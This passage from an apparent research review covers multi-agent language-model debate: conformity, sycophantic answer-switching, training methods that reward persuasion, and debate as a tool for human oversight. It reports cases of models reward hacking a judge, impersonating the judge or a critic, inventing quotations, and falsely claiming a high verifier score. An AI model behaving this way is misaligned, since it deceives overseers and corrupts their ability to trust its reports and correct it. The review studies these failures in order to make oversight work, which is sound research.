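More than half of Shu's programs are missing from the main results, and agents were more often closely split on these than on the rest. Of the 277 programs that dropped out in the first debate round, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had been right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the rest. The results therefore describe debates about fairly easy cases, and arguments may have more influence, or less, when agents are closely divided.

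Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of those 277 losses. Shu repeated the analysis without it and found almost the same convergence, with unanimity rising from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so Doubao's votes don't explain the convergence. The repeated analysis can't show what would have happened on the missing programs, because they never went on to later rounds and it covers only 298 programs.

A smaller test on 141 problems from MATH-500 followed the same pattern. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, all ten of the closest splits disappeared, and the number of problems with a wrong consensus rose from one to seven. The test lacked some of the controls, so it doesn't show how much of the convergence in mathematics depends on peers.

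### Giving GPT-4o answers, then reasons

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran a similar comparison with five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. The agents disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. Eight of those 1,048 lacked records of the revised answers. On the other 1,040, every agent revised its initial answer in three separate conditions. The table gives answer changes and individual accuracy for the disputed questions, and the accuracy of the vote for all 4,900.

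| What the agent saw | Changed its answer (%) | Individual accuracy (%) | Vote accuracy, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | – | 36.9 | 76.2 |
| Only its own answer | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
| Peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 |

Here too, most of the change came from giving the agents a second attempt. Peers' reasons made individual agents slightly more accurate, but the vote was no more accurate than when the agents reconsidered alone, and the full exchange used 57% more tokens.

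To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. When these agents saw their peers' answers without reasons, 29.3% adopted one of them. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The 29.3% probably overstates the peers' influence. In a separate check on GPQA, identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers 22.4% of the time, so an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try without seeing its peers' answers.

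Another 487 cases are more revealing, because the agent kept its answer when asked to reconsider and when shown only its peers' answers, and switched only after reading their reasons. It switched from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the remaining 175.

Seeing their peers' reasons made agents more likely to switch answers, but no better at choosing the right one. When agents saw only answers, 33.1% of those that started wrong and had a right peer switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of those that started right switched to a wrong one. When agents also saw reasons, these figures rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. All four figures are adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's initial answer.

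The number of correct peers had a much stronger effect. In another test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

They also tried to protect the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer by prompting them to think independently. This reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

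### Right answers abandoned

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* measured how such switches affect the final vote. It used teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 100 questions per benchmark and five repetitions. On CommonsenseQA, debate did worse than a vote on the initial answers for all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU it did worse for seven teams, and the accuracy of the team with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. But on GSM8K's mathematics problems, six of the ten teams improved. The accuracy of the team with three GPT-4o-mini agents barely changed on any benchmark.

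Across these debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents with the right answer were most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed with them. Pressure from the majority could explain this, but an agent may also be alone in its right answer because the question is hard or because it guessed luckily, and an agent that guessed may answer differently on a second attempt even without peers. The study has no control in which agents revise alone, which would help separate these explanations.

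Some researchers attribute these flips to sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, which earlier work had mostly studied between models and their users. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy in debate as agreement that puts harmony above the agent's task. Among debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, they measured the share that did not end with every agent right. On CommonsenseQA, that share was 86.4% with two copies of Llama 3.3-70B and 49.4% with three.

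A majority can't explain the first figure, because there is no majority when two agents disagree. The failures also include debates in which both agents keep their answers to the end, so a failure doesn't always mean that the correct agent gave in.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score how much each agent echoed its peers without reasoning of its own. Across their CommonsenseQA set-ups, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring instructions, which direct GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

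Yao and colleagues test this more directly with personas. Their prompts placed each agent on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker", which disagrees when it sees reason to, to "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even if that makes it less accurate. Two Qwen3-32B agents scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA without personas. With personas, they scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on the combination, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Less agreeable agents therefore did hardly any better than agents without personas, while more agreeable ones did somewhat worse. The paper recommends mixing the two personas, although a Qwen and Llama pair did best on this benchmark when both were troublemakers.

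People in groups also conform, but perhaps less than models do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared group discussions among models with discussions among people and found that the models followed their peers' answers more closely when revising their own.

### Changing the relationship but not the problem

If agents weighed only reasons, a sentence about their relationships shouldn't affect their answers. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added such sentences to the prompts of three-agent teams. One type described each agent as responding favorably or unfavorably to the others' opinions and proposals.

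With a team of Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, changing this description from unfavorable to favorable raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 33.8% to 76.9%. The favorable description made agents more willing to agree on both right and wrong answers. Right consensus rose from 22.6% of these questions to 44.9%, and wrong consensus rose by about as much, from 11.2% to 32.0%.

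Relations between the agents made little difference to how often they overturned a wrong majority. When two agents began with the same wrong answer and the third with a different one, the team agreed on the right answer in 4.4% of cases with unfavorable relations and 4.8% with favorable ones.

Friendly relations between agents did not generally improve accuracy either. Shen and colleagues found that fully favorable relations led to lower accuracy than an ordinary prompt in 10 of 12 combinations of team, benchmark and type of relation. Even describing the relations as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12.

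On questions of opinion, a similar change in framing affected how much agreement agents expressed far more than which option they chose. Qian ran debates on 50 political and social questions between recent models, including GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and varied the tone of the instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had first chosen.

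Arguments somewhat weakened agents' support for their earlier statements, but the agents didn't change sides. Qian asked agents how far they still endorsed their earlier statement after either a peer's argument or neutral filler of the same length. Endorsement was lower after the argument, more clearly for Qwen than for Inkling. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. A partial shift like this is reasonable when no option is the right answer.

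### Reasons that do change answers

Batra and colleagues separated the effect of answers from the effect of reasons in ordinary debate messages. They showed an agent its peers' messages in full, only the final answers, or the messages without the final answer line, and measured how the odds shifted between the agent's own answer and the peer's. On Qwen3.5-9B, answers alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8, and reasons without the answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, reasons accounted for 69% of the combined effect on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B.

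The remaining text could still mention the answer, so some of the influence credited to reasoning may come from the answer itself. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this more strictly by removing every stated answer, and the content of the reasoning still influenced agents.

The reasons an agent writes after switching are weaker evidence of why it switched. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers respond immediately, before writing any reasoning. In debates between copies of Qwen, 65.4% of these agents already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The debating agents often chose an answer before explaining it, though their peers' arguments may well have persuaded them.

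The stated author of a message also affected the agents' preferences. All three models favored a peer's text more when it was presented as their own earlier response. Saying that an author had a record of good answers influenced the agents more than calling the author a professor.

Reasons can also lead agents to a wrong answer when no majority supports it. Hao and colleagues paired an agent with one peer that supported a wrong answer, and varied how the peer presented it. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

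| What the peer provided | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible but false reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models responded most to reasoning that addressed the question. Only GPT-4o was clearly more likely to accept empty text than a bare claim, and DeepSeek was less likely to. GPT-4o's acceptance rates are inflated because the questions came from debates in which it had seemed to abandon right answers. The messages also differ in length, which may explain some of the increase in acceptance.

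The most favorable results for debate come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. In one, Rachel says she and Violet have the same role, Violet says Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says exactly one of the other two is telling the truth. If Rachel and Violet are both knights, Olivia's statement is false, so she can't be a knight. An agent can check each step like this against the puzzle.

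The agents first assigned a role to every player, then debated each player's role in turn, revised their assignments, and voted on each role. The table shows how often all the roles were right.

| Players in the puzzle | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Single agents before (%) | Single agents after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
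| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

Agents could not have made these gains by following the initial majority, which was usually wrong and did worse than the average agent. But the procedure also made each agent work through the puzzle again, player by player, and there was no control in which agents did this alone. GPT-5 broke ties in the vote, which may have helped a little.

Wu and colleagues also found signs of majority pressure. When its wrong answer matched the majority's, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. The researchers suggest that weaker agents defer to consensus, but a weak agent may also be unable to solve the step, whatever the other agents answer. The figures cover only agents that started out wrong, so they don't show agents giving up right answers under pressure.

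When agents followed reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had rated as sound, they reached the right answer more than 90% of the time. Otherwise, the rate was mostly below 55%. But DeepSeek-R1 may have rated arguments partly by whether they led to the right answer, which would make this result less informative than it looks.

### Tasks, models and the number of opponents

The type of question explains some of the conflict. In a logic puzzle or a word problem, an agent can check the steps of another agent's argument. One CommonsenseQA question in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". No derivation can settle that, so an agent can rely on little except its own preference and the number of peers who disagree. With the same models and nearly the same prompts,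 debate harmed every team on CommonsenseQA and helped most teams on GSM8K.

How much debate can help also depends on how often the initial majority is right. In Shu's study, the majority was right about 92% of the programs before any debate, so there were few errors to correct. The initial vote on the puzzles was wrong most of the time, which left far more room for good arguments to change the answer.

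Models also differ in whom they yield to and when. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models act as auditors and then challenged their estimates without offering new evidence. Most models revised their estimates when a colleague challenged them, but not when the client's finance chief did. Some moved only toward the more cautious figure, while others moved in either direction. The study didn't test debate, but it shows why a conformity rate measured in GPT-4o or an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to other models.

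A full argument may sway an agent more than one peer's vote does, but less than many votes do. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one full solution had roughly as much influence as two or more short endorsements. The models were small and every message supported the right answer, so the ratio may not hold when peers disagree. If it roughly does, a lone agent with a good argument has a fair chance of persuading two peers, as in most of the puzzle debates. It would usually lose to six peers who agree with each other when it has only 400 characters to make its case.

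## Can models be trained to use each other's answers better?

Prompting agents to think independently or aim for the truth has done little to help them choose between their own answer and a peer's. Several research groups have therefore trained models on debates to give them practice reading other solutions and revising their own.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check final answers against a key. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several responses to each problem. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five responses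 are right, those two have an advantage of about +1.2 and the other three about −0.8. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If the five responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### How UMAD trains a debate

Qiao and colleagues extended GRPO to debates in a method called UMAD (uncertainty-guided multi-agent debate). They trained pairs of agents on 7,500 problems from MATH. In each training debate, the two agents answer independently, read both solutions and answer again. Correct answers earn a reward in both rounds.

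Ordinary joint training uses only this reward. It sometimes produced agents that replied with little more than "I agree with the other agent's answer", which earns the full reward whenever the other agent is right. UMAD makes two additions, the first of which is a reward for influence:

*r*ᵢ = [*η* / (*N* − 1)] Σⱼ Δ*R*ⱼ,

summed over agent *i*'s peers. Δ*R*ⱼ is the change in peer *j*'s correctness in the next round, and *η* is 0.25. In a debate between two agents, an agent earns an extra 0.25 if its peer then changes from wrong to right, and loses 0.25 if the peer changes from right to wrong.

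Qiao and colleagues use this reward as a stand-in for epistemic gain, the information a message provides about an agent's hidden belief. The two differ greatly, because a persuasive falsehood can provide epistemic gain, while the reward counts only changes in correctness. This makes the reward a safer training target, but it gives no credit to a message that moves a peer from a hopeless approach to a promising one if the peer still answers incorrectly.

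An agent also earns reward when its peer fixes a mistake without its help. Subtracting the group average removes the typical effect of a second attempt, but each message in the paper's pseudocode gets only one reply, so chance still has a large effect on the reward.

The second addition changes how much each response counts in training:

*A*′ = exp(−*αŪ*) × *A*.

*A* is the ordinary advantage and *α* is 0.25. *Ū* is the average of −log *p* over the response's tokens, standardized within the group, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A response one standard deviation less confident than average counts 0.78 times as much as usual, and a response one standard deviation more confident counts 1.28 times as much.

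This weighting is a proxy for instability, but it measures confidence in the wording of a single response rather than how much the final answers vary. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the two don't always match.

The weighting applies to both right and wrong responses. It strengthens the penalty for confident mistakes but also gives less credit to correct solutions the model was unlikely to write, which may be the ones it most needs to learn.

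### What UMAD improved

Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B together with the stronger Qwen3-4B for two epochs (passes through the training problems). They tested the pair in five-round debates on five sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained each model alone with ordinary GRPO for 15 epochs and then had the two debate. The table shows average individual accuracy, counting the initial answers as round 1.

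| Training | Weaker agent, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 5 (%) | Stronger agent, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAD | 37.6 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 54.1 | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| Each model alone | 38.3 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| UMAD, influence reward only | 38.5 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UMAD, confidence weighting only | 37.3 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 61.6 | 64.8 |

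Without training, the weaker agent averaged 54.8% after five rounds, so UMAD added almost 12 points. The agent's initial answers did not improve, so the gain came entirely in the later rounds. On MATH500, it scored 83.3% after one exchange, more than the 79.6% its partner had scored at the start, so it can't have been only copying. The improvement continued through five rounds, although the training debates had only two.

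The stronger agent did better with separate training, at 67.8% compared with 65.8%, so someone who wants the most accurate single agent after a debate would train the models separately. The difference in training length may explain part of this result, since 15 epochs gave the stronger model much more practice at solving problems alone.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, gave puzzling results. Joint training with neither addition brought the weaker agent to 60.2%, the same as separate training. Adding only the influence reward lowered this to 53.5%, and adding only the confidence weighting lowered it to 55.9%, yet adding both raised it to 66.5%. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the two additions complement each other, but differences between training runs could also produce this pattern. The three random seeds in this comparison vary only the sampling at test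 time, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

The average again gives a lot of weight to the smallest problem sets. For the weaker agent, almost three quarters of UMAD's average lead over separate training comes from AIME, where the lead is about seven problems out of 60. The lead is 3.6 points on MATH500 and 0.7 on GSM8K.

Training two copies of Qwen2.5-3B together helped little. After five rounds, the first copy averaged 42.0% with UMAD, compared with 39.8% without training. Qiao and colleagues suggest that identical agents give each other too little new information.

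Measured instability also fell from round to round after UMAD training, but it would do so in any debate that makes agents reliably right.

### Training against debate collapse

Tang and colleagues also train agents with rewards based on uncertainty, but they measure uncertainty within a single debate instead of by repeated sampling. An agent's own uncertainty depends on how often it changes its answer. Uncertainty between agents is the share of agent pairs that disagree, averaged over all rounds. System-level uncertainty is the average of three measures: the entropy of the final answers, an indicator that is 1 if any agents disagree and 0 otherwise, and the share of agents whose removal would change the vote.

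On GSM8K, system-level uncertainty averaged 0.67 when the final answer was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. The paper's training method, UDPO (uncertainty-driven policy optimization), rewards low uncertainty at all three levels and a correct final vote.

Some of these incentives conflict with the purpose of debate. An agent that corrects a mistake loses part of its reward for stability. Disagreement among the initial answers also lowers the reward, although a debate needs some variety to correct anything. Agents with high uncertainty get larger rewards for stability but smaller ones for correctness.

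Suppose the three uncertainty rewards and the correctness reward have equal weight, with a maximum of 1 each. Three agents that give the same wrong answer in every round earn 3 out of 4. If two agents are right throughout and the third is wrong throughout, the vote is correct, but the team earns at most 2.7. The real weights vary between agents, so this example only illustrates how the method could favor a wrong consensus over a correct majority.

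The reported gains are nevertheless large. With five different models debating for five rounds, UDPO raised accuracy from 68.4% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, accuracy fell to 84.8% without the system-level reward, to 86.5% without the reward for stable answers and to 88.2% without the reward for agreement.

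There are several reasons to be cautious about the UDPO results. Tang and colleagues don't compare UDPO with models trained separately, or describe how they kept training and test questions apart. The models' scores before training are also surprisingly low. Five copies of Qwen-3-8B scored 65.8% on GSM8K after debating, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored about 83% alone in Qiao and colleagues' tests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem with the set-up.

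The gains are also hard to reconcile with one another. The three overall gains average 19.0 points, but when Tang and colleagues group questions by uncertainty, no group gains more than 18.3 points on average.

### Learning to debate or learning to solve problems

An agent may do better in debates after training because it has become better at mathematics. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility directly. They trained copies of Phi-3-mini, a 3.4-billion-parameter model, using scores from a verifier, a second model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Each agent's reward depended on the score of its own answer and the scores of all agents' later answers.

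Training left solo accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged, at 60.9% before and 60.4% or 61.1% after, depending on which round's model was tested. But it improved accuracy in debates, even on a task not used for training. After training on ANLI, where the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, agents improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over a three-round GSM8K debate, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

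This is better evidence of a general debating skill than UMAD provides, but agents may have learned to follow the verifier's scores instead of weighing the reasoning. The published revision prompt shows them the verifier's score for every solution, and the verifier was right about 91% of the time on GSM8K.

Park and colleagues also use a simple game to explain why both agents should train together. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success working alone and a 40% chance contributing an unfinished idea, but success is certain in the next round if both agents contribute. Contributing is worthwhile only if the partner also contributes at least half the time. An agent that trains with an uncooperative partner therefore learns to work alone, but two agents that train together can learn to cooperate.

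Park and colleagues selected 1,280 successful debates from 12,800 and trained the model to imitate them, but accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third rounds. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) had more success with imitation by training separate models to generate answers and critique them, each on its own part of the data.

Debates can also provide training data without an answer key. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model debate for two rounds, then trained the model to prefer complete responses that reached the majority answer over those that didn't. With Llama-8B on MATH, the accuracy of the vote after debate rose from 32.8% to 59.7%.

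To see what the exchange added, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the majority answer among the initial responses. With the same type of training, this raised Llama-8B's solo accuracy on MATH by 3.7 points, compared with 17.1 points for training on debates. But for the smaller Qwen-2B, a different type of training on the initial majority did slightly better than training on debates. Including peers' solutions in the training prompts raised the accuracy of the final vote on GSM8K by 1.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the model.

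Some of the improvement came from models learning to finish their responses within the 256-token limit. Training reduced the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K responses without a readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%. On GPQA, the model's reported score rose 16.3 points from 0.5%, which still left it below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Samanta and colleagues report that their gains persist without the token limit.

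Training on the majority answer also reinforces errors when the majority is wrong. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's existing biases.

### The risk of rewarding persuasion

UMAD rewards an agent for persuading its peer to change its answer. The answer key limits the risk of rewarding misleading arguments, because an agent gains only when its peer becomes right and loses when its peer becomes wrong. But the reward doesn't depend on why the peer changed its answer, so a careful derivation and a confident but unsupported claim both receive 0.25 if they lead the peer to the right answer. Qiao and colleagues warn that optimizing for persuasiveness could produce convincing but manipulative content in subjective or sensitive areas.

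The agent being persuaded may also learn to defer to its partner by habit. After UMAD training, Qwen3-4B's initial answers on MATH500 were right about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B would therefore get more reward by always copying its partner than by always keeping its own answer. This habit would do harm with a less reliable partner.

One test would be to give both the trained agent and the untrained model plausible wrong solutions and compare their responses. Qiao and colleagues report no such test, but Tang and colleagues tried something similar with UDPO by having one of five agents introduce subtle errors. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6% with trained agents and 54.9% with untrained ones. This result is encouraging but has the same weaknesses as their main results.

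Persuasion becomes a greater problem when a model decides the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The Gemini model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, an example of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task.

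Training the model to criticize solutions as well reduced this problem. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. With no length limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words.

Agents can also exploit a verifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. During MAPoRL training, Park and colleagues saw agents write very short answers, repeat tokens and add text after the final answer to raise their scores, and introduced a penalty for each. In one debate, an untrained agent wrote in its solution that the verifier had given it 0.932 out of 1, when the real score was 0.13. A peer that believed the claim would have had a strong reason to adopt a wrong answer.

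Checking only final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, found that after agents debated medical questions, they contradicted one another less but their reasoning became less similar. A reward for correct or matching answers wouldn't measure this change in reasoning.

Training can also omit the reward for influence. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train critics that read three initial answers and then write their own. A critic's advantage is

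2(*R* − *a*) + *L*,

where *R* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, *a* is the share of initial answers that were right, and *L* is a small adjustment that favors short correct answers. Leaving *L* aside, a critic that is right when only one of the three initial answers was right gets 1.33, and one that is right when all three were right gets nothing. It gains nothing by persuading anyone.

Subtracting *a* changes only how strongly each problem affects an individual training update. It doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward on a given problem, because a critic can't change *a*. Pulici and colleagues, however, say the subtraction explicitly trains critics to improve on the initial answers.

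On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 39.9% to 41.9%. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model trained on its own with much more data, scored 44.3%.

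## Can an overseer rely on an answer reached by debate?

An overseer can read the agents' arguments and choose an answer, or accept the answer the agents agree on. There is more evidence about the first approach, but much of the favorable evidence comes from experiments in which the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't.

### Judges who haven't read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, to argue over hard questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters defended opposite answers and could quote short passages to a judge, who had to choose an answer without reading the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with language models as debaters and both people and models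 as judges. Both studies also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study and judges | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The first figure is an estimate based on how unsure the judges were at the start. In Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive models made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody contradicted the adviser. But when Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

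Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a critique of using consultancy as a benchmark. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this test on nine sets of questions. When judges couldn't see the text, all but the weakest did better with a debate than alone, although reading the text worked better still. When judges and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage. Much of the earlier gain therefore came from debaters revealing passages the judge couldn't see.

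### Judges with the same information

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with each solution before the weaker judge labeled it.

Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the other two, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, tending to summarize the critic's view instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five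 pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that the critic's first message provided almost all the benefit, so an overseer may need only one independent critique and the time to check it.

Training puts more strain on a judge, as reward hacking showed in 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues. By the time training was 30% complete, the model trained without a critic was adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases. The model trained alongside a critic didn't do this, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first model reply to the critic partly made up for the judge's weakness.

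A weak judge may do better if the models cooperate rather than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cooperation beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of debating models.

Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. Random answers after the debate would have produced about half the gain from debate, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages also imply a sample of 92 people, for which 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance.

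Several judges voting together did better than one. Group votes after the debates were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

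Debate was less dependable with models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges and gave some of them false beliefs about the topic. Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

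Even a careful judge can fail if a debater makes an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

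Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, says the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false. Under the rules of the 2018 proposal, her opponent, Bob, has to point to a false claim, but he can't tell which ones are false. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that has no factor, and Alice will win.

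In each round of prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob estimates how likely these are to be true, separately and in combination, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses them if he was wrong in the other direction. The points depend on the person's judgment in the last round and, in earlier rounds, on whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous ones.

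In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice can't find the factor either, so she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check the range, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she would gain nothing.

The guarantee has two parts. First, for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and keeps her from winning on average. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per step, so a step can't contain many.

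The second part is that an honest Alice can win, but only if she can correctly answer every smaller question in her argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*,

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority finding changes only if a quarter of those studies turn out to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument fails whenever any one of its ten steps fails, *ρ* is 10, because ten separate 10% risks can add up to certain failure.

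The protocol may reject a correct answer from Alice if she has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect during training.

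The guarantee also assumes that the person judges the final claim correctly and that training leads both debaters to strategies close to the best available. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show that current models would learn to debate this way. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

### The same answer for different reasons

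When agents debate without a judge, the overseer gets a transcript and, usually, an agreed answer. Wang and Yang give an example in which three agents all recommend atropine for an abnormally slow heartbeat. The recommendation is correct, but the agents give three incompatible explanations of how the drug works, at least two of which must be wrong. An overseer who saw only the vote would miss these errors.

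To measure how often reasoning diverges like this, Wang and Yang ran debates between three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on about 500 questions from each of two medical datasets. The agents answered independently and then revised once. Software split their explanations into steps and compared the steps of agents that gave the majority answer. One model flagged steps that contradicted each other, and another scored the remaining steps for similarity in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The software then matched each step with the closest one in the other agent's explanation.

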